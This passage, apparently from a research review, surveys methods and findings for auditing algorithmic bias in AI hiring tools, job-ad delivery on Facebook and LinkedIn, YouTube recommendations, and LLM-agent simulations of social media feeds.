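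The altered-name test and the adverse-impact test can give opposite results. If Black men pass about 33.6% of the time and Black women 36.7%, the ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths line. The model would pass an adverse-impact audit even though it treats equal candidates differently because of their names. The invented firm's model fails the audit but would pass an altered-name test. An auditor who runs only one of the tests will miss either direct discrimination or a proxy for it.

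An and his co-authors extend their result to the American workforce and estimate that such scoring could affect about 150,000 Black men and more than a million women, even if employers used it only for entry-level jobs. These estimates are relative to a hypothetical scorer that ignores names, but recruiters don't ignore names either. Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions in their experiment. Whether switching from recruiters to a language model would help or hurt Black men depends on how differently the two treat them, which An's résumé experiment was not designed to measure.

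### Assigning applicants at random

Several trials have a human baseline, though most of them change only one step of the hiring process. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomised the interviewer. They worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on 48 postings for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm received 70,884 applications. It randomly assigned 67,056 to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and the main comparison covers 53,660, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). In every group, human recruiters judged the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

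Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there 30 days later. These are relative increases, so a 10% chance of an offer would become 11.2%. Since starts and retention rose by nearly the same proportion, the extra people hired were about as likely to stay as everyone else. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Humans made the hiring decisions, so the trial doesn't estimate the effect of software that decides alone. If the number of places was fixed, some of the additional offers might otherwise have gone to applicants in the human group.

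Selection bias affects any comparison among applicants who chose their own interviewer, and employers may also draw conclusions about applicants from that choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same trial. In the model, firms that treat the choice as information make better hires, while weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment.

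*Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, a blog post from the recruitment-software vendor FactoryFix, reports that applicants in the AI interviews perceived less gender discrimination. These perceptions don't show whether the gap in offers between men and women changed.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs on the recruitment platform micro1. In one experiment, 1,108 candidates took the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who saw the AI's report or to one who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score. A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. The pass rate was 46% for candidates chosen with the report and 29% for the others. Both groups had taken the AI interview, so the difference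 comes from the report alone.

Their other experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applications for one frontend engineering job (an earlier draft counts about 37,000). Roughly 70% of applicants received an invitation to the AI interview, and the rest went through ordinary résumé screening. Thirty-five people from each route had a final interview, again with a manager who did not know their route. Nineteen from the AI route passed (54%), compared with 12 from the résumé route (34%). The 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −3 to 43 points. The interval for the first experiment's 17.5-point gain only just excludes zero, so the two experiments together make a real improvement likely but leave its size uncertain.

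This result describes the quality of the shortlist, not an applicant's chances. More than twice as many people competed for the 35 places on the AI route as for those on the résumé route, so each had a smaller chance of reaching the final interview. About 75% of those invited never finished the AI interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues calculate that candidates spent about 45 hours for each hour the interview saved a recruiter.

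With 70 finalists, the trial is too small to show whether gaps between groups widened or narrowed at the final stage. There are signs of change earlier on. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, and the AI's scores favoured people with less experience. When the researchers ranked the same candidates by both scores, the third of them who gained most from the AI ranking averaged 2.7 years of experience, and the third who lost most averaged 5.6.

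### The same interviews, scored twice

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison with recruiters that the pymetrics study lacks. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States, and 1,019 applicants completed recorded interviews. Each interview was scored by a widely used commercial AI tool and by at least one of four professional recruiters. Because the tool and the recruiters judged the same people, differences between applicants cannot explain differences between their scores.

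| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

On average, the recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations above women, a gap that chance could plausibly explain, while the AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men. Women reached the recruiters' shortlist at about 0.85 times the men's rate, which passes the four-fifths test, but men reached the AI's shortlist at about 0.64 times the women's rate, which fails it. These ratios pool three jobs, and as the pymetrics results show, each job would need its own test.

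Whether the AI's gap is unfair depends partly on whether it reflects real ability. Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in the recruiters' score. This favours the AI, but its score explains only about 2% of the variation in who found work, and finding a job doesn't show how well someone does it. The AI also read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the answers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether recruiters judged the words differently or were influenced by the speaker's voice and face.

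The study randomised the interview format among 3,296 applicants. Of those who only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video call, 68% took part, and of those asked to record an interview, only 40% completed it. The recorded format deterred women more than men, leaving a group 5 percentage points more male than the group that faced no interview. The product therefore widened the gender gap among applicants at the interview stage, then reversed it in the scoring. An audit of the scores alone would have overstated how many women the system delivered.

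### Telling applicants who will judge them

The software can change who applies before it scores anyone. In an earlier trial, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, invited 726 applicants for a web developer job to answer the same written questions and randomly told them that either AI or a hiring team would evaluate the answers. Women's completion rate was 69% with AI and 52% with the hiring team, while men's was 48% with AI and 60% with the hiring team. In a survey of technology workers, women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may help explain the result.

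The economists then asked 507 technology workers, most of them with hiring experience, to score a sample of the applicants, and randomised what the evaluators could see. With first names visible, they scored men 74.5 out of 100 and women 71.6. With names hidden, the gap vanished, which suggests it came from the evaluators' knowledge of gender. With names visible and the AI's score added, the gap fell to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In this trial the AI tool narrowed both the gap among applicants and the gap in the evaluators' scores. But the tool had rated men and women about equally, and one with a strong bias might have widened the gap in the evaluators' scores.

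Other experiments have not reproduced the effect on applications. In the 2026 trial, telling people that AI would evaluate their recorded interviews lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, and the effect was no different for women. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found the opposite effect in an online experiment. When ChatGPT alone evaluated the applications, the share of women who chose to apply fell by 4.6 points and the share of men by 3.2. The participants competed for prize money and compared four kinds of evaluation, while the 726 web developers in the field trial wanted a real job and heard about only one. The field trial is probably the better guide to what people do when a job is at stake, but it covers one vacancy in 2021, and applicants' opinions of AI may have changed since. Replaying the model would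 not detect these effects, because the vendor's records contain only the people who finished applying.

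## Job advertisements: separating the delivery algorithm from advertisers and prices

People can apply only for jobs they hear about, and on social media the platform chooses who sees each job advertisement. That choice also depends on the employer's instructions and on what other advertisers will pay, so a mostly male audience does not by itself show why fewer women saw the ad. Outside auditors cannot rerun the platform's model, but they can buy ads as any employer would and study who receives them.

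An ad reaches a person in two stages. The employer first writes the text, picks an image, defines a target audience, sets a budget and chooses an objective, which tells the platform what to maximise. With a reach objective, the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. With a conversion objective, it looks for people who will click or apply. Then, whenever someone in the target audience opens the app, the platform auctions the free slot among the advertisers who want that person. The highest bidder doesn't always win. On Facebook, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the slot goes to the ad with the highest total value:

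total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given person is to take the action the advertiser wants. Most employers set only a budget, and Facebook places the individual bids for them.

In an invented example, an employer bids $2 for a click on a job ad, and the quality score is zero. Facebook predicts that a man and a woman are each 1% likely to click, so the ad's total value is 2 cents for each. The best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for the man, but a clothes shop's ad is worth 3 cents for the woman. The job ad reaches only the man because of the price of reaching the woman. Suppose instead that the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for both people, but Facebook predicts that the woman is only 0.5% likely to click. The job ad is then worth 1 cent for her, and it reaches only the man because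 of Facebook's prediction. The employer would see the same audience figures in both cases.

Prices and predictions are two of several possible sources of skew. The table draws mainly on the list in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021). The table's last column refers to the paired design, in which an auditor runs two ads at once to the same audience.

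| Source of skew | Example | Could it make two paired ads reach different audiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's targeting | The employer uploads a mostly male contact list | No, both ads have the same target audience |
| Who is online | More men than women browse that evening | No, the ads run at the same time |
| Rivals' bids | Shops pay more for women's attention than for men's | Not alone, because both ads face the same rivals |
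| The ad's content | One ad has a picture of a male worker | Yes, unless both use neutral text and images |
| Employer's objective | The employer asks for clicks, and the platform expects men to click more | Yes, so auditors repeat the test with a reach objective |
| Platform's prediction | The platform expects men to respond to one job and women to the other | Yes, and this is what the test looks for |

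### When women cost more to reach

In the best-known case, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019, *Management Science*) ran ads for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that they meant to be gender-neutral. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Facebook showed the ads to more men than women, even though it had more female users and women were more likely to click. The leading explanation is rival advertisers' bids.

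If predicted clicks had determined who saw the ads, they should have reached more women, since a higher action rate raises an ad's total value. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the result to price. Women's attention is worth more to advertisers, so rivals bid more for it, and the science ads lost more of the auctions for women. In their account, nobody wanted fewer women to hear about science careers, but shops' ordinary commercial interest in women changed who saw an unrelated ad through the auction.

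Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people who saw it fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. When the researchers targeted all American users, the correlation between the budget and the men's share was −0.88. The likely reason is that a small budget buys only the cheapest slots, while a larger one also buys some expensive ones, which more often reach women. The researchers did not observe the prices, but they changed only the budget, so the ad's content and targeting cannot explain the shift.

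Whether the platform caused this skew depends on what it is compared with. Another platform with a similar auction might have shown the ad to the same audience, because the same rivals would have outbid the employer there. But Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead show some ads to a random sample of the target audience. Compared with that alternative, the auction causes all of the skew that prices produce.

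The most direct way for an employer to correct the skew would be to buy separate ads for women, but *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) explains that American advertisers may not target job, housing or credit ads by gender. Because of this rule against discrimination, the employer's main remaining option is to spend more.

### Two ads in the same auctions

To isolate the platform's predictions, an auditor needs a comparison in which prices are the same on both sides. Ali and colleagues developed the paired design for this purpose, and the 2021 audit refined it:

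1. Build an audience in which viewers' gender is known. Facebook reports this, but LinkedIn reports only where viewers live. The auditors therefore took names from North Carolina's voter register, using only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. In some trials they swapped the halves.
2. Choose two real vacancies that need similar skills, at employers whose existing staff differ in gender.
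3. Write neutral ads and run both at the same time, with the same audience, objective and budget ($50 each).
4. Compare the share of women who saw each ad, using a z-test like the one for adverse impact.
5. Repeat the test with a new audience, because the platform may have learned who responded the first time.

The auditor doesn't need to know what share of the people online during the test were women, because that share is the same for both ads.

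In the invented auctions, suppose the auditor adds an ad for a jeweller with the same $2 bid. If prices are the only cause of the skew, both ads lose the woman's slot to the clothes shop and have equally male audiences. If predictions are the cause, Facebook may rate the woman 1% likely to click on the jeweller's ad, which then wins her slot, and the two audiences differ. Comparing the two ads therefore cancels out the skew due to prices without measuring it. Two ads that each reached 70% men would pass the test, although women would still have seen too few of both.

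Ali and colleagues targeted ads for eleven kinds of job at the same audience, over the same 24 hours and with the same bidding strategy. Over 90% of the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were men, and over 70% were white. Over 65% of the people who saw the ads for janitor jobs were women, and over 75% were Black. Other advertisers' bids alone cannot explain these differences, because the ads competed for the same people at the same time.

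Facebook could reply that more men are qualified for lumber work. American law lets employers prefer people on the basis of genuine occupational requirements, so this reply might matter in court. The 2021 audit addressed it by pairing jobs with similar requirements. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, for example, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men while more than half of Instacart's were women. The auditors ran each pair three times in February 2021 and counted the trials with a statistically significant gender difference:

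| Pair of employers | Existing workforce | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart (drivers) | 2% women; over 50% women | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Nvidia and Netflix (software engineers) | 19% women overall; 35% in technical jobs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers (sales) | 18% women in car dealerships; 62% in jewellery shops | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

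With the conversion objective, all nine Facebook trials showed a skew. Qualifications are an unlikely explanation because the advertised jobs required similar skills. LinkedIn's one significant result only just crossed the significance threshold, and the paper describes its direction inconsistently.

The LinkedIn samples were too small to rule out a small skew. In one trial, the auditors could infer gender for 474 impressions (showings) of the Domino's ad and 426 of the Instacart ad. Women made up 49.2% and 54.5% of these, a gap of 5.3 points in the expected direction, but z is only 1.6. With 2,000 impressions of each ad, the same gap would have been clearly significant. LinkedIn also withholds locations when two or fewer people in a county see an ad, so gender was unknown for 31% to 44% of impressions in the trials for which the auditors gave a breakdown.

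### Learned behaviour or the platform's objective

Ali and colleagues also investigated whether Facebook learned from people's reactions while an ad was running or predicted those reactions in advance. They took pictures stereotypically of interest to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square. In a test on all American users, the ads with "male" pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the ads with "female" pictures. Viewers could not react differently to squares that looked identical, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing audiences on that basis.

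This test doesn't show what the software learned from, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Women may have clicked less often on similar ads, in which case the prediction reflects their behaviour. The software may also have learned from records of earlier, already skewed audiences. Corpus and Koenecke note that if groups engage with ads at different rates, equal delivery performs worse even when every prediction is accurate.

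Users' habits affect who sees a vacancy only because the platform ranks people by their expected response, even if the platform is right that it reflects those habits. Comparing the objectives an employer can choose helps to separate the employer's contribution. The gap between paired ads on Facebook shrank when the auditors switched from conversion to reach, so the conversion objective probably increased the skew. Some skew remained under reach, which asks only for as many viewers as possible, and Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for that part.

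None of these audits measured how many hires changed. Suppose that skewed delivery means one ad is shown to women 1,000 fewer times, and that 1% of impressions lead to a click, 5% of clicks to an application and one application in 50 to a job. On average, women would then make ten fewer clicks and 0.5 fewer applications, and get 0.01 fewer jobs. The loss would be smaller if the platform had correctly skipped women who wouldn't have clicked, or if women found the vacancy elsewhere. It could still add up across thousands of vacancies, and it would be larger for jobs that employers advertise on only one platform. A platform could measure the loss by randomly assigning vacancies to different delivery rules, but employers would have to report whom they hired.

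### Meta's correction and later audits

Since these early audits, Facebook's owner, Meta, has changed its delivery system in the United States by building the Variance Reduction System under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice. It introduced the system for housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads later that year, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025).

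The system compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with a benchmark, the group's share of all the ads Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days. If women receive 40% of a job ad's impressions and the benchmark is 50%, the variance is 10%, meaning that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the benchmark. The system then raises or lowers the employer's bids to close the gap. It doesn't need to identify the cause of the gap, so it could offset high prices for reaching women as well as skewed predictions.

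In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues measured the system's effect by running the same ad twice and declaring one copy a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, because Meta does not allow undeclared housing ads. The copies went to separate random audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition could have differed slightly between the two audiences.

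The system brought the racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. But across all 36 pairs, which also covered gender, it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The researchers reached more people in every group, at lower cost, by splitting an ad's budget between groups, so the higher cost is not inevitable.

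The settlement also measures impressions instead of people. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced.

The correction seems much weaker for job ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad a job ad, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. When they declared it a housing ad, about 43% was Black. The test used one product ad rather than a real vacancy and looked only at race, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job ads had little effect.

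In Europe, regulators have ruled against Meta using much simpler evidence. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought Facebook ads for real British vacancies. Women made up 95% of the people who saw an ad for nursery nurses, while men made up 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Each figure alone could partly reflect prices and who was online. The large difference between the ads is better evidence about delivery, provided they ran under the same conditions.

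After similar tests in the Netherlands, the country's human rights institute ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute found no age discrimination. A lawyer for the complainants says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025, a ruling Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

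Corpus and Koenecke studied a Google Search campaign in which an American state agency advertised help for small businesses between April and November 2024. Google consistently showed the ads to more users it had labelled male than users it had labelled female. The researchers had no paired ad, so the skew could have come from Google's predictions, from rivals' bids or from men searching for business advice more often. They reduced the skew by splitting the budget among men, women and people whose gender Google could not infer. They could do this because the campaign did not advertise jobs, housing or credit.

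Missing or wrong demographic labels can also hide a real skew. Only a few American states record race in their voter files, so auditors elsewhere have to infer it from names and addresses. Imana and colleagues show that errors in these inferences make paired tests less sensitive. Suppose two ads reach 500 people each, and 55% of the first audience and 45% of the second are Black. The true gap of 10 points gives a z of 3.2. If the auditor misclassifies one person in five in each group, the measured shares become 53% and 47%, z falls to 1.9, and the platform passes the audit. Auditors who know the error rate can correct for it, and in Imana and colleagues' simulations the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

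## Simulated users: YouTube recommendations compared with user choice

Auditors of job advertisements can run two ads against each other in the same auctions. YouTube's recommendations are harder to audit because they depend on what a user has watched, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. Suppose someone's viewing log lists 60 videos, 30 from far-right channels. The log mixes what YouTube recommended with what the person wanted, so nobody can tell from it how many of the 30 the person would have found anyway. A researcher could instead program a test account, often called a sock puppet, to click on whatever YouTube recommends. If 12 of its 60 videos came from far-right channels, the researcher would know what YouTube offers such an account, but not what the person would have watched without the recommendations.

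Studies of viewing logs mostly point to users' choices. According to the summary in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people often reach videos through links on other websites, and viewers of extremist channels tend to subscribe to them. But a recommendation may have introduced those viewers to the channels.

Test accounts have given more worrying results. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 of them by having each account watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. They recorded each account's homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times. Accounts trained on very right-wing videos got another very right-wing video as their first homepage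 recommendation 65.5% of the time. Accounts trained on very left-wing videos got another very left-wing video 58% of the time.

Along the trail, the videos became only slightly more extreme. The average for the very right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. But the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one. Even a 2% chance at each step adds up to a 33% chance over 20 steps.

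These accounts always accepted the next recommendation, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what real users click on. Their audit shows that YouTube's recommendations can lead to such channels, but it can't show how many people follow them there, or whether those people would have reached the channels without the recommendations.

### Bots that begin as copies of a real person

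Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two kinds of evidence. Their design has five steps:

1. Take a real viewing history. The researchers drew sequences of 120 videos from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the measurement company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They picked 125 sequences, 93 of them from the far-right group. Only about 1% of all the sequences belonged to that group, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.
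2. Log four bots in to separate accounts and have all four watch the person's first 60 videos. YouTube then has the same evidence about each of them.
3. Let one bot, the control, watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three follow only recommendations. One takes the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the sidebar and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. Score every video by the political leaning of its channel, and subtract each recommendation-following bot's score from the control's.
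5. Repeat the run, on average 2.6 times per person, because YouTube gives even identical accounts slightly different recommendations.

On the scale used, 0 is the centre, one standard deviation is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the person's. The baseline gap in the regression was 0.016 for the random sidebar bot, 0.029 for the "up next" bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so watching 20 of them would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06. For centrists, the bots and the control differed little. The gap did not change over the 60 steps, and a similar experiment with far-left viewers produced much the same results.

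The design also helped answer the older question of why people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards. Either YouTube overreacts to the burst or their interest has grown. After such bursts, the gap between the person and the bots was wider than usual, which suggests that the person's interest had grown.

In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist's history. Within roughly 30 more videos, their sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage's adjustment further but made no difference to the sidebar.

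Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. That is probably right about the heavy viewers they studied, but the gap between the person and the bot isn't quite the causal effect of having a recommender, because the control bot replays choices that a person made with recommendations on the screen. In the invented example, the person watched 30 far-right videos and a bot following recommendations watched 12. Without recommendations, the person might have watched 20, in which case the recommender added 10, or 35, in which case it removed 5. The experiment is evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads passive viewers to more extreme videos than they would have chosen. It can't rule out a smaller effect of this kind, or the possibility that recommendations from years earlier helped form the preference.

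The bots also hold no opinions, so they can't close a video in disgust or come to agree with it, as a person following the sidebar might. The researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so they could have missed a slow change in what YouTube recommends. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said that the change had cut watch time of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Earlier alarm about radicalisation may have been justified, but nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system to check.

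Such audits have become harder to repeat because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube no longer offers the data access many of them relied on. Researchers can still automate an ordinary browser. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) did this from machines in Kyrgyzstan, using each account only once so that one run could not contaminate the next. To make the bots more lifelike, *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on real people's behaviour on short-video platforms, and found that the content the agents received narrowed significantly as they watched. Some of that narrowing may come from the users' own taste, as with the Instagram user who watches only dog videos.

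### Favouring extreme videos without spreading them

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small model to show how test accounts can drift towards extreme videos even though real people mostly don't. The model has 600 simulated users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right, and each extreme topic appeals strongly to only a few users. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's and suggests 20 videos based on what those ten watched.

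When simulated users clicked at random, as a simple test account does, the recommender showed them more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they never watched more of the extreme topics than they would have if they had chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

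A made-up example shows how this can happen. Far-right videos make up 75 of the 600 in the catalogue, and the recommender over-represents them by putting 4 in a list of 20. A bot clicking at random picks one 20% of the time, which is the figure an auditor using only that bot would report. A centrist who is ten times as likely to click on each of the other videos as on each far-right one picks a far-right video 4/(4 + 160), or 2.4%, of the time. The recommender learns from these choices and soon lists only one far-right video, which lowers the figure to 1/(1 + 190), or 0.5%. Without a recommender, the same person would pick a far-right video 75/(75 + 5,250), or 1.4%, of the time. The recommender amplifies this person's far-right viewing at first, from 1.4% to 2.4%, and later reduces it to 0.5%.

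Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two findings are compatible, not that YouTube works this way, and they tried only one set of parameters. The model also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it can't address the most worrying possibility, that recommendations change those tastes. The result doesn't depend on the content being political, and they expect the same pattern for a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry.

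Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, offer supply and demand as an alternative to recommendations in explaining the audience for extreme videos. Supply is easy because one person with a webcam can make an hour of political video in an hour and live on viewers' donations. Demand already existed among many people who had grievances, free time and few social ties, and who found little on television that matched their views. Munger and Phillips found that viewing of the extreme right on YouTube had been falling since mid-2017, so YouTube's demotion of such content in January 2019 can't have started the decline. They concede, though, that nobody outside YouTube can fully separate viewers' interest from algorithmic promotion.

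Their account still leaves YouTube partly responsible, because the platform provides the free hosting and some of the payments. The recommender also affects supply in their account, since small channels can tag and title their videos to appear beside popular ones. Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, puts most weight on audience measurement, the likes and view counts from which creators learn what their viewers want. Like some of the payments, these counts are incentives that the platform supplies.

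### Segregated networks without a ranking algorithm

People might also sort themselves into camps on a platform that didn't rank posts, by following those who agree with them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this on a simulated platform with 500 users. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each user, with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen users could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

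The users soon divided by party. Their E–I index, which is the share of follows that cross political groups minus the share that stay within one, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. The most popular tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers.

Larooij and Törnberg describe these patterns as arising without recommendation algorithms, but half of each user's basic timeline was much-reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple kind of ranking. Their chronological version is better evidence because it showed strangers' posts newest first. Segregation did not fall in that version, and the link between extreme views and popularity became stronger. Attention became much more equal, though, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. In this simulation, ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the inequality and apparently none of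 the segregation. The most effective remedy for segregation was a feed that promoted empathetic and reasoned posts, but it still left about 87% of follows within a group.

The segregation came from the simulated users' decisions about whom to follow, which a language model generated by imitating Republicans and Democrats. If the model exaggerates party loyalty, the network will be too segregated regardless of the feed. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, found that the field does too little to validate such simulations.

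Small changes in wording can also alter the outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, simulated an echo chamber of 100 users and rewrote each persona from bullet points into prose. The correlation that measures how far users interact with people of similar views shifted by 0.19 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a repeated game between two agents, reformatting a persona cut GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation from 98% to 23%. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), they called for the most thorough checks on simulations meant to guide policy. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and saw the same broad patterns, which partly answers this objection.

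Simulated people also vary less than real populations and drift towards an "average persona", according to reviews summarised in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats this lack of variety as a limit on what such work can claim. It matters a good deal for extreme content, because the viewers of interest are about one in a hundred and a simulated population of average people may include none of them.

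Simulations also produce different results. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one in which agents drift towards consensus unless researchers give them confirmation bias, and another in which thousands of agents polarise on their own. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) revisits a third, in which showing agents the posts of like-minded users can increase polarisation, so the choice of feed does matter in that simulation.

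The best argument for using simulated people is that they sometimes predict how real people respond. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at Meta, reports the effect of adding verified news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users. The effect was in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and similar in size for each unit of added news. The team did not make the same comparison for moving news up the feed, which had the largest effect in the simulation.

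### Changing one detail of an account on X

Researchers can send artificial users to a real platform instead of simulating one. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American presidential election. GPT-4o operated each account using one of 14 personas that specified age, gender, location, education and politics. It read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account spent half its sessions on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed.

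The table gives the share of posts of each type in the chronological feed, and how much larger or smaller that share was in the algorithmic feed. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4%* |
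| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6%* | −1%* | −17% |

A feed that only reflected users' politics would not have given left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts. However, the comparison measures more than the effect of ranking, because the algorithmic feed also includes posts from authors the account doesn't follow. These results don't contradict the YouTube findings, because the baseline on X was a chronological feed, while on YouTube it was a person's own viewing.

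The more novel part of the experiment varied one profile detail at a time, much as résumé studies vary only the applicant's name. Of the 80 accounts that shared a persona, 20 had a profile that matched it. The others differed in one thing that X could see or infer: 20 in date of birth, 20 in a display name that suggested another gender, and 20 in an IP address from another place. All 80 ran on the same instructions, so any systematic difference in what X showed them came from the altered detail. Human users can't be compared this way, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in behaviour as well as age. Once the accounts' feeds diverged, their clicks could diverge too, and the measured effect includes that.

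The altered details made almost no difference when averaged over all personas. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. But when Morosini and colleagues analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and joint tests showed real variation among personas for every type of post. The same profile change seems to have increased a type of content for some personas and decreased it for others. Averaging hid these differences, as pooling did in the pymetrics records. With only 20 accounts in each group, the researchers call this part exploratory and don't rely on any single persona's result.

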